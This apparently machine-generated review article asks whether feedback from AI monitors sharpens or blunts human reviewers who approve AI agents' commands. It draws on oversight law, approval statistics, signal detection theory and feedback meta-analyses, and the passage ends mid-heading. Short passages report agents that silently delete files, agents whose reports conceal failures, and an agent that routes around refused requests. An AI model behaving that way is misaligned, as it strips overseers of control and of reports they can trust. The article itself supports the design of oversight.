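# When feedback from AI monitors improves or degrades human overseers' judgment

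## What overseers do, what AI monitors can tell them, and how judgment is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer judges the system's outputs or actions and approves, rejects or escalates them. Overseers make mistakes and seldom find out about them. A separate AI system, called an AI monitor, could assess their judgments and report back to them. These reports may not improve their judgment, since research on feedback has found harm as well as benefit. Few experiments have tested AI monitors with people who oversee AI, so most of the evidence comes from similar settings, such as workers graded by software and referees whose calls are overturned on video review.

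Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Their framework includes developers who watch for trends over weeks and compliance officers who enforce rules, but it focuses on the person who checks individual outputs in real time and can stop them.

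In the European Union this will soon be a legal duty for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers to build each system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the pull towards over-reliance), override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page lists the design duty as starting on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. Neither article requires anyone to tell overseers how their past judgments turned out.

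There is also no agreed test of whether the duty has been met. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which is sensible but hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. Singapore's IMDA comes closer to a measurable test. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends regular audits of human oversight, and monitoring how often people override the system and how quickly they respond.

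### A reviewer and an agent

Some overseers are reviewers who approve or block the actions of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can run commands, edit files or send data. Before running a command, the agent shows it to the reviewer, who allows or blocks it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026.

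Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the full plans that the agent showed them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, though they knew that they were being evaluated. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since handed it most of the checking, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

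A high approval rate does not show why the reviewer approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Formal control also does not guarantee that people will stop an agent from overreaching. In one condition of an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for what the agent could do without asking. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that still went through.

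### Why the reviewer learns so little from the work

Most actions are harmless, so even an inattentive reviewer is right nearly all the time. When an approved action does cause damage, the damage may surface weeks later in someone else's work, or never. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe agents that silently edit or delete files and agents whose reports conceal failures. Approval prompts often don't help reviewers spot harmful actions either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script authorises whatever code the script contains.

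Reviewers learn even less from blocking a command than from approving one, because a blocked command never runs and they don't find out whether it would have done any harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, after a practitioner refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

Gaube and colleagues list missing feedback loops among the causes of lost expertise, and suggest feedback on past outcomes as one way to support overseers who have to interpret what they see. They cite no experiment for this design suggestion. The tools to provide such feedback already exist. To compare manual approval with the classifier, Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. If Anthropic had sent each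 grade to the person who approved the action, the model would have been an AI monitor.

### Advice, feedback, correction and evaluation

Suppose the agent asks to run a clean-up script that will delete customer records. A machine could give the reviewer advice before the decision by recommending that they block the script. It could give feedback after the reviewer approves the script, by reporting an hour later that the records are gone and pointing to the line that showed they would be. It could make a correction by halting the script after the reviewer approves it, so that the reviewer learns of the mistake by being overruled. Or it could carry out an evaluation with consequences, by counting the approval against the reviewer in a score that a manager uses for pay or promotion.

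The discussion below covers feedback, correction and evaluation. All three affect later cases through what the reviewer learns, what they come to expect and how hard they try. A correction also repairs the case at hand. Advice changes what the reviewer knows about the case at hand, so someone who follows good advice will decide better without becoming a better judge. The boundaries are not always clear, since the same weekly error count is feedback when it is private and evaluation when it goes in a personnel file.

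### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of decisions a reviewer gets right is a misleading measure of their judgment when bad cases are rare. If 100 of 1,000 actions are bad, a reviewer who approves every action without reading it is right 90% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments on noisy evidence, handles this better. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Every action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad actions look more suspicious on average than good ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are in the reviewer's impressions. The reviewer flags every action above a cut-off, called the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before calling an action bad.

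Both come from two numbers, the share of bad actions flagged (the hit rate, H) and the share of good actions flagged (the false-alarm rate, F):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means the reviewer can't tell good from bad at all. A c of zero means the cut-off is midway between the groups, and a negative c means the reviewer needs less evidence to flag something.

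Suppose the reviewer judges those 1,000 actions, receives feedback for some weeks, and then judges another 1,000 with the same mix of good and bad actions. Before the feedback, the reviewer flags 69% of the bad actions and 31% of the good ones. Afterwards, the reviewer flags 84% of the bad actions and 50% of the good ones.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad actions flagged (of 100) | 69 | 84 |
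| Good actions flagged (of 900) | 279 | 450 |
| Overall accuracy | 69.0% | 53.4% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Criterion, c | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The reviewer now catches more bad actions but makes fewer correct decisions overall, so whether the feedback appears to have helped depends on which is counted. The reviewer is exactly as good as before at telling a bad action from a good one, and only the criterion has moved, by half a standard deviation towards flagging. Two people can also differ only in their criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d' of 2.0.

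A shift in criterion can still be worth having. In the example it bought 15 extra catches for 171 extra false alarms, so it pays if letting a bad action through costs more than about eleven times as much as stopping a good one. That is easy to believe of a command that could wipe a production database and hard to believe of one that overwrites a scratch file. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests for people who check AI-assisted work, gives the general rule. In the reviewer's terms, the best policy is to flag an action when the evidence favours "bad" over "good" by at least

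β* = (share of good actions ÷ share of bad actions) × (value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

If there are nine good actions for every bad one and a miss matters as much as a false alarm, β* is 9, and the reviewer should flag almost nothing. If a miss matters fifteen times as much, β* drops to 0.6, roughly where the reviewer in the example ended up. On this account, over-reliance is flagging too little for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is flagging too much.

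This makes some common measures of oversight look weak. IMDA recommends monitoring override rates, but in the example the rate would rise from 348 to 534 per thousand, which a manager could easily mistake for growing skill. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% over a session. The right remedy depends on whether tired testers noticed less or noticed as much but objected less, and we can't tell which because Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for them.

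Calculating d' also requires knowing which actions were bad, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. The usual solution is to place seeded items, which are test cases with known answers, among the real ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked a language-model system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. This gives a d' of about 1.1, close to the imaginary reviewer's, with a far more cautious cut-off (c is about 0.7). A handful of seeded items per person gives little information about that person's judgment. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The standard correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

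### The error-catching rate

The error-catching rate is how often the human judges correctly when the AI is wrong. For a reviewer who sees only the agent's proposals, it equals the hit rate, because every bad action is an error by the agent. The two rates differ when the AI also gives verdicts, as a classifier does, because it can then label a safe action unsafe as well as an unsafe action safe.

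Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 actions. The reviewer judges 560 of those 800 correctly, along with 100 of the 200 that the classifier got wrong, for an overall accuracy of 66%. Months later, the reviewer relies on the classifier more and judges 680 of the 800 correctly but only 50 of the 200. Overall accuracy has risen to 73%, while the error-catching rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. Overall accuracy hides this fall because the classifier is right four times as often as it is wrong. If the classifier would run anyway, catching its errors is most of the reason to have a reviewer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the same rate as the probability that the human is right given that the model is wrong, and report that it was lower among raters who had AI assistance.

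The rate needs a second figure alongside it, because a reviewer who contradicts the classifier more often without good reason will catch more of its errors by luck, but will also overturn more of its correct verdicts.

### What would count as better or worse

Feedback clearly improves judgment when it raises sensitivity and degrades it when it lowers sensitivity. A change in criterion improves judgment only when it moves the cut-off closer to where it should be, given the harm each type of error causes. The same message could therefore help a reviewer who approves everything and harm one who already flags too much. Studies that report only accuracy, or only how many problems reviewers caught, often can't show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

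Effort matters separately from skill, because reviewers have to look at a case before they can judge it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. They asked people to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in twenty minutes. Participants often went through every answer one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Feedback could plausibly make reviewers more or less willing to keep looking. When bad cases are rare, a loss of effort may not show in accuracy for a long time. Time per decision is the easiest sign of effort to collect, though a slow reviewer isn't necessarily careful.

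A gain in judgment may not last once the feedback stops. A reviewer who does well only while receiving messages may be relying on the monitor, and would be a poor safeguard if it failed. Evaluators can test this by turning the messages off and continuing to seed test cases.

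## Meta-analyses of feedback and the theory drawn from them

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have compared people who receive feedback with people who don't. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect such studies, convert the results to a common scale, average them and check which study features are associated with larger or smaller effects. None of the large meta-analyses of feedback covers people who oversee AI. The closest evidence they include comes from several hundred trials on health professionals, mostly doctors deciding what to prescribe and which tests to order.

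Most later work starts from Kluger and DeNisi's *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), which has been cited more than 4,000 times. Until then, most psychologists assumed that feedback improves performance. Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a shorter article, traces this belief to two people. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, news of success was a reward and news of failure a punishment, so both should improve performance. Thorndike did notice that school grades can impede learning, and blamed their vagueness and the comparison with classmates. In 1956 a widely cited review by Ammons concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. Ammons admitted that the evidence on motivation was informal, and part of it was only that people like to receive feedback, which doesn't show that they work better afterwards. The makers of an AI monitor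 could easily make the same mistake if they took overseers' enthusiasm for its messages as a sign that the messages worked.

Ammons also left out unfavorable results. Pressey had tested a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether each multiple-choice answer was right. The device improved learning in most cases but reduced it in others, such as learning Russian vocabulary, and Ammons reported only the improvement.

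### An average gain and a wide spread

Kluger and DeNisi screened about 3,000 papers and kept 131, which compared the performance of people who received feedback with that of people who did not. These papers yielded 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations.

They expressed each comparison as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose reviewers without feedback catch 50 of 100 planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If reviewers with feedback catch 54, d is 0.4. This d is different from the d' of signal detection theory. If feedback only made reviewers flag more, a study that counted caught errors would find a substantial d even though d' had not changed.

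The mean d was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback scored higher than about 66% of the people without it. But in more than 38% of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

Some negative results would turn up by chance even if feedback always helped, because estimates from small studies scatter around the true value (sampling error). Kluger and DeNisi found that the effects had a variance (the square of their standard deviation) of 0.97, of which sampling error accounted for only about 0.09. If feedback had a true effect of 0.41 everywhere, sampling error of that size would push about 9% of the comparisons below zero, less than a quarter of the share that Kluger and DeNisi found below zero.

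A few unusual studies could also have distorted the results, so they repeated the analysis without one laboratory's studies and without the outliers. The mean effect fell slightly, to 0.38, and about a third of the effects were still negative, so a few extreme experiments don't explain the harm. Each effect is an average over a group, and some people in a group with a negative average will have improved, so these results don't show that feedback harms a third of the people who get it.

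### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the spread. For example, suppose the reviewer who approved a clean-up script that deleted customer records gets a message about it from an AI monitor an hour later.

People first compare what they learn about their performance with a standard or goal, and a gap between the two prompts them to respond. If the reviewer's standard is that no destructive command gets through, the message creates such a gap.

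The reviewer can respond in four ways:

- change their behaviour, for instance by reading scripts to the end before approving them
- change the standard, by deciding that one bad approval a month is normal in this job
- abandon the standard, and go on clicking without much caring what gets through
- reject the message, perhaps because the monitor didn't know that the records were due for deletion

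A reviewer's judgment can improve only if their behaviour changes, but a change in behaviour may not improve it. For example, a reviewer can avoid further misses, and so close the gap between the miss count and the standard, by blocking every script that looks unfamiliar. This shifts the reviewer's criterion for blocking without making them better at telling which scripts should be blocked. The theory concerns performance in general and does not distinguish between a shifted criterion and better judgment.

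People hold many standards at once, but their attention is limited, and a gap affects behaviour only while they attend to it. Kluger and DeNisi arrange the processes that control behaviour in a hierarchy. The top level concerns the self and includes wanting to be competent or to keep the respect of colleagues. The middle level is task motivation, the effort to do the job at hand. The bottom level is task learning, where people attend to the details of how the job works, such as what an option does in a delete command.

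The theory's central claim is that feedback changes what people attend to, which explains how two messages about the same mistake could have opposite effects. Task-focused feedback, such as "Line 14 deletes every record older than a year, including active customers", directs the reviewer's attention to the script. Self-focused feedback, such as "You have approved more dangerous commands than anyone else on your team", directs it to the reviewer's own standing. That leaves less attention for the next script, and the reviewer may also be upset. Praise carries the same risk because it is also about the person.

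Kluger and DeNisi expect this to do the most damage on complex tasks, which need all the attention available. On simple tasks, a self-focused message may even help, much as an audience tends to speed up easy work and hinder hard work. They mention a master's thesis in which participants had to pick the odd one out of three lights and then hit it. When an experimenter sat beside them, participants moved their hands faster after choosing. They also took slightly longer to choose, but that difference could have been due to chance. A reviewer answering an approval prompt also has to decide and then click, so one who gets quicker after feedback may only be clicking faster.

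The theory also has to explain why good and bad news had similar effects on average. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that people react to feedback in two ways at once. They find it more pleasant to beat the standard than to miss it, while how aroused they become depends on the size of the gap, in either direction. These reactions may affect performance differently and partly cancel out, though Kluger and DeNisi present this as an idea to test. CEBMa's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019), a summary for managers, offers another possible explanation. It describes an experiment in which praise raised performance on creative tasks but lowered it, relative to criticism, on tasks that call for vigilance. If that holds generally, an average over both kinds of task would show little difference between praise and criticism, and praise would work less well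 than criticism for oversight, which calls for vigilance.

### What went with larger and smaller effects

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi sorted their comparisons by features that should draw attention towards the task or the self, and by the kind of task. The table gives the mean d for each group after the exclusions.

| Feature of the feedback or task | Mean d with the feature | Mean d without it |
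| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback gave the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback showed progress since earlier trials | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Feedback contained praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback was discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threat to self-esteem was high (rather than low) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task was complex (rather than simple) | 0.03 (marginal) | 0.55 (marginal) |
| Task consisted of following rules | 0.19 | 0.36 |

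The first five rows fit the theory well. Messages that gave people something to use on the next attempt did better than average, and messages that invited them to think about their own worth did worse. The result for praise is the most telling, because the older view treated praise as a reward that should improve performance, but the groups that received it gained almost nothing.

The statistical evidence for task complexity was marginal, despite one of the widest gaps in the table. The evidence was also marginal for goal setting and computer delivery, both of which were associated with larger effects. The computer result would be encouraging for AI monitors if the evidence were stronger. But computers that delivered feedback before 1996 typically reported scores or right answers, which people had little reason to take as a judgment on themselves. A language model's fluent comments on someone's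 reasoning might feel much more like criticism from a colleague.

The last two rows matter most for oversight. A reviewer has to work out what a script will do, which is often a complex task, and then decide whether a policy allows it, which is a rule-following task. Feedback had a small average effect on both kinds of task, and almost none on complex ones. Kluger and DeNisi (1998) note that the people who probably need feedback most therefore gain least from the usual kind. They also speculate that deliberate, rule-based thinking suffers more than intuition when attention goes elsewhere.

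Feedback from a well-designed monitor, such as an explanation of what a script would have done, may do much better than the average of 0.03 for complex tasks, because that average combines useful messages with discouraging ones. But someone who proposes such a monitor can't use the overall mean of 0.41 to estimate its effect.

### How well the theory survives its own test

Kluger and DeNisi inferred where people's attention went from descriptions of the feedback, assuming that praise directs attention to the self and a correct solution directs it to the task. Because they didn't observe attention itself, the results in the table are compatible with simpler explanations. For example, a correct solution contains information that praise lacks, and people could learn from it whatever they were thinking about.

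The features also tended to occur together. Feedback designed to discourage participants usually threatens their self-esteem too, and may omit the correct solution. The table compares one feature at a time, so each row may partly reflect the effects of other features.

Two predictions had less support. Comparing people with others was expected to direct their attention to the self and so weaken the effect of feedback, but it didn't reliably do so. Whether the message reported success or failure didn't reliably matter either. This second result counts less against Thorndike's successors than it might seem, because they expected both kinds of message to help, but it does rule out the popular advice to keep feedback positive as a general rule.

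Much of the variance also remained unexplained. Kluger and DeNisi write that the type of task clearly matters, but that they have no theory of which features make the difference. They could not say why feedback should affect tennis players differently from managers. This weakens any prediction about a new kind of work, such as approving an agent's commands. There is also a risk of using the theory to explain too much after the fact. If a monitor's messages fail, someone can always say that they drew attention to the self, and nobody can show otherwise without measuring attention.

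The theory is also mainly about motivation. The 1998 article does not cover learning, except to note that earlier reviewers had found that feedback harmed people who were learning judgment tasks. This gap is important here because an overseer's sensitivity depends largely on what they have learned to notice. The modest claim that feedback about the task tends to work better than feedback about the person holds up best.

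### Students

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants. Hattie had earlier put the average effect at 0.79 standard deviations by averaging the results of existing meta-analyses, but some of these included the same studies, which were therefore counted more than once. The 2020 analysis used the individual studies instead and produced a mean of 0.55, which fell to 0.48 after 35 extreme values were removed. Some of those values came from a review of music as a reward for learning, which reported an effect of nearly 12 standard deviations for one comparison.

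Even 0.48 is probably too high. Some of the studies had no control group and only tested students before and after the feedback, and students usually improve between two tests anyway. Those studies averaged 0.63, while the controlled ones averaged 0.42. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations, 0.49 compared with 0.36, which suggests that researchers either have trouble publishing disappointing results or don't try to publish them.

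The controlled figure is almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Wisniewski and colleagues included the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's original data in their analysis.

They found that 17% of effects were negative before they removed extreme values, compared with Kluger and DeNisi's 38%. The difference may come from the before-and-after studies, the restriction to education, or both. Students differ from a reviewer who has approved commands for a year, because they are usually trying to learn material that has known answers and will soon need what they learn from a teacher's comments.

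What the feedback contained made a large difference:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Mean d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward or punishment, with little information | 39 | 0.24 |
| Right or wrong, typically with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| Correct answer plus help with how to work and monitor oneself | 42 | 0.99 |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. They attribute the highest figure to students learning what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time. For the reviewer in the example, that would mean learning that the script deleted active customers, that its name had suggested routine maintenance, and that checking the date filter would have exposed the problem. A language model could write such an explanation for every mistake at little cost, which no human supervisor could do.

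The 0.99 may be unreliable, however. The researchers classified the studies from their abstracts and could assign a type to only about a third of the effects. The top group contains only 42 effects, which varied widely. The analysis also compares different studies, so a teacher who gave richer feedback may have taught a different subject or a more receptive class. An AI monitor has a further difficulty, since it can usually see what the reviewer approved but has to guess why.

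For measures of motivation, such as persistence and interest in the task, the mean effect was lower, at 0.33, and 21% of the effects were negative. Most of the negative effects came from rewards or punishments that carried little information. Written, spoken and computer-assisted feedback did not differ significantly in their effects. This doesn't support Kluger and DeNisi's marginal result in favour of computers, but it also doesn't suggest that feedback is less effective when a machine delivers it.

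A small part of the data concerns people already doing a job. Feedback from students to their teachers, mostly in universities, had a mean effect of 0.35, based on only 27 effects.

### Health professionals

In health care, audit and feedback means measuring how clinicians have practised over some period, comparing this with a standard, and telling them the result. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, distinguish it from decision support, which prompts a clinician about the patient in front of them. The same distinction separates feedback to an overseer from advice. Early in the twentieth century, the American surgeon Ernest Codman was already arguing that every hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, because otherwise surgeons could not know their own errors.

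The newest large review is *Audit and feedback* (2026), from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. It covers 292 randomised trials. The search for trials ended in June 2020, so they predate the present generation of language models. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the feedback most often targeted prescribing and the ordering of tests.

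The reviewers measured the effect on 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a doctor followed the recommended practice, from 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement or got worse. When the reviewers weighted the trials by size and allowed for several outcomes from the same trial, the mean gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. They also report an odds ratio of 1.47, which a standard formula converts to a d of about 0.21, roughly half of Kluger and DeNisi's average.

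Some of the gain may come from measures other than feedback. More than half of the trial arms included education for clinicians, others included reminders, and effects were larger in arms with more of these additional measures. The reviewers judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

Effects were larger when:

- the data described the individual rather than the team
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark
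- a respected colleague whom the clinician already knew was involved
- clinicians could discuss the feedback instead of only reading it or listening to it
- someone helped them engage with it, and it came with a plan for improvement

An AI monitor could easily supply individual data, a benchmark and specific suggestions. It can't be a respected, long-standing colleague, but an organisation could have a senior reviewer go through the monitor's findings with each person.

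Comparison with others looks better here than feedback intervention theory would suggest. Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no significant difference, but comparing them with the best did, and trials that tested peer comparison directly against no comparison also favoured it. These results may be consistent with the theory if the best performers' results serve as a goal, since Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with goals to keep attention on the task. A league table that shows a reviewer in last place could have quite a different effect. The pooled results don't settle which kinds of comparison help and which don't.

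Clinicians who started from poor performance gained more, which also seems at odds with Kluger and DeNisi's remark that those who most need feedback gain least. The two findings may concern different problems. A doctor who rarely follows a prescribing guideline often knows how to follow it and has plenty of room to improve. Someone who performs badly because the task is hard needs a skill that a report of the shortfall doesn't teach. This suggests that an AI monitor should distinguish reviewers who don't open the script from those who open it and miss the deletion. A reminder of their record might be enough for the first group.

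Researchers on audit and feedback have since extended Kluger and DeNisi's theory into clinical performance feedback intervention theory, which Ivers and Foy describe. The newer theory also draws on interviews and other qualitative studies of clinicians who received feedback. It adds that clinicians must take in the message, accept it, perhaps check it, and form an intention to act before they change what they do. Its three main hypotheses are that clinicians have limited capacity to deal with feedback, that they hold strong beliefs about how to care for patients, and that feedback works best when it directly supports what they have to do.

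The theory also allows for two kinds of harm that an average score can hide. People may manipulate the data to appear to meet a target. Or they may concentrate on what the audit measures and neglect more important work, which Ivers and Foy call tunnel vision. A reviewer whose monitor reports only on deleted files might become very good at spotting deletions while letting data leave the company. Ivers and Foy add that clinicians may lose confidence in an audit based on routine records, which often lack the detail needed to tell whether a decision was appropriate. An AI monitor that works from logs has the same weakness.

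### Doing more of the recommended thing and judging better

All three meta-analyses found that feedback had a positive effect on average, that its effects varied far more than chance would explain, and that in a substantial share of cases it produced no gain or a loss. All three also found that feedback works better when it includes guidance on what to do next. But most outcomes in these studies were scores or compliance rates, which can improve without a gain in sensitivity.

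*Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* reports that, in trials on medical imaging, feedback probably slightly reduces the number of scans clinicians request, though the size of the reduction varies. It is unclear whether the remaining requests are more appropriate, and the evidence on this is of very low quality. The reviewers warn that clinicians may be cutting necessary and unnecessary scans at a similar rate.

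If that is happening, it is worse than a shift in criterion. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for 84% of the patients who need one and 50% of those who don't, and feedback leads the doctor to order a tenth fewer in both groups. The rates fall to about 76% and 45%, and d' drops from 0.99 to 0.82. A doctor who had only raised the cut-off would have dropped mostly doubtful scans, but this one has also become worse at telling the two groups apart. Anyone who looked only at the total number of scans would still count the feedback as a success.

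An AI monitor that reported only missed dangers could likewise lead a reviewer to block more commands, both dangerous and harmless. Seeded items would reveal this only if some of them were harmless.

Averages are also a poor guide to what a new programme will do. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six trials of feedback meant to reduce low-value care, which is treatment or testing that does patients little good. The odds of such care fell by 18% on average. But the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar new programme would plausibly lie, ran from a 52% fall to a 40% rise. A new programme could therefore increase the care it was meant to reduce.

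### Why more trials have not settled the design

*Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports that three successive Cochrane reviews over ten years reached the same conclusion, that audit and feedback generally brings small but potentially important improvements. Despite the growing number of trials, it remained uncertain when feedback helps most and how to design it. The median gain was 7 points in the first review, in 2003, 4.3 in a later review of 140 trials, and 2.7 in the newest. Clinicians who already perform well have less to gain, so this decline could appear without feedback becoming less effective if recent trials had started from better practice.

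The findings on repeated feedback are harder to reconcile. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* recounts that the review of 140 trials found larger effects when clinicians received feedback more than once. That made sense, because a second report of the same problem is harder to ignore than the first. In the newest review, which has about twice as many trials, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, a result Cochrane's reviewers call contrary to expectations.

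Repeating feedback may weaken its effect if clinicians tire of the reports. But organisers may also repeat feedback mainly where a problem is stubborn, in which case repetition would accompany poor results without causing them. The trials randomly assigned clinicians to receive feedback or not, but mostly did not randomise whether they received it once or several times, so comparisons between trials provide only observational evidence about repetition. The same applies to nearly every feature in the tables and lists above, including praise, complexity and detailed explanations.

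The question of repetition is pressing for AI monitors because they could comment on every decision a reviewer makes, hundreds of times a week. The audit trials offer little guidance on feedback this frequent, because even monthly reports are rare by comparison.

Trials that directly compare one way of giving feedback with another would be more informative, but researchers have run few of them. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback* found only five in an earlier review of 85 trials. The newest review includes more, and they support peer comparison and designs that help clinicians find and act on high-priority problems. An organisation with an AI monitor could run such trials more cheaply than a hospital can, because software can randomly assign different messages to reviewers and insert the same test cases into everyone's work. Kluger and DeNisi urged practitioners in 1998 to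 test feedback before assuming that it works.

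## Experiments on what feedback says and when it arrives

To isolate what makes feedback work, experimenters give everyone the same task and vary one feature of the feedback. Most of them tested schoolchildren or students on short tasks, so their results are stronger evidence of what makes feedback work in those settings than of how it would affect overseers.

### Comments and grades

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, compared three kinds of feedback in twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israel. Pupils made words from a set of letters and, in a second task, came up with ideas such as new uses for an object. Pupils in four classes received a one-sentence comment on each task, for example that they had found quite a few words and could perhaps find more long ones. Pupils in another four received a grade from 40 to 99 that showed how they had done relative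 to their classmates, and those in the remaining four received both. The comments contained no new information, since the instructions had already explained that the number and length of the words counted.

The table gives average scores on the word task before any feedback and in the last session, when pupils expected no more of it.

| Feedback | High achievers, before | High achievers, last session | Low achievers, before | Low achievers, last session |
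| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grade | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Pupils who received only comments improved, while those who received grades got worse, including strong pupils with good grades. On this task, adding a comment to the grade made their performance even worse.

Butler also asked pupils to recall their feedback. At least part of the comment was remembered by 95% of pupils who received only a comment, but by only 45% of those who also received a grade, nearly all of whom remembered the grade. Among pupils whose comment suggested using more long words, over 90% of the comment-only group later did so, compared with 35% of those who also received a grade. The recall figures come closer to measuring attention, which Kluger and DeNisi could only infer, and they fit the theory that a score draws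 attention away from the task.

Butler's experiment has three weaknesses. It randomised whole classes but analysed pupils individually, which overstates the certainty of the results if classmates resemble one another. The analysis also left out the middle half of each class, as noted in a 2019 opinion article in Education Week. And every group got feedback, so the experiment lacks a baseline. An earlier experiment with 261 pupils, reported in Butler and Nisan's *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (1986), did include a no-feedback group, and comments did better than either grades or no feedback. The finding that adding a grade cancels the benefit of a comment is less secure, because students in a later experiment reported similar rises in intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) after comments alone and after comments with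 grades.

Psychologists also disagree about why grades do harm. Butler argues that grades make pupils think about their ability instead of the task. Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, accused Butler of misdescribing their rival theory, in which feedback weakens interest when people experience it as control. Butler, in *On the Psychological Meaning of Information About Competence*, answered that their criticism reflected their emphasis on autonomy. For AI monitors, the disagreement affects whether a private rank that reviewers can look up when they like is a problem. It may be harmless if control does the damage, but not if comparison does. Butler's grades compared pupils and may also have felt controlling, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

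Among high achievers who received grades, interest fell from 6.4 on a seven-point scale before any feedback to 5.6 while they expected another grade, and then to 4.5 once they expected none. Interest among high achievers who received comments rose from 6.0 to 6.6 over the same sessions. Good reviewers who are motivated by a monitor's scores might therefore become less interested in the work if the scores stopped.

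In *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*, Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera report experiments in professional schools, which found that people who expect a grade become more concerned not to do badly. A reviewer with that concern might block anything doubtful to protect their record. In *Feedback type as a moderator of the relationship between achievement goals*, Anseel, Van Yperen and colleagues (2011) gave 939 people a web-based work simulation. Those who wanted to outperform others reacted worse to comparative feedback than those who wanted to master the task, and this indirectly affected performance. The two groups did not differ in this way when the feedback referred only to the task. So competitive reviewers could react worst to a league table, even though a manager might think it ideal for them.

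### Feedback on the person and on the method

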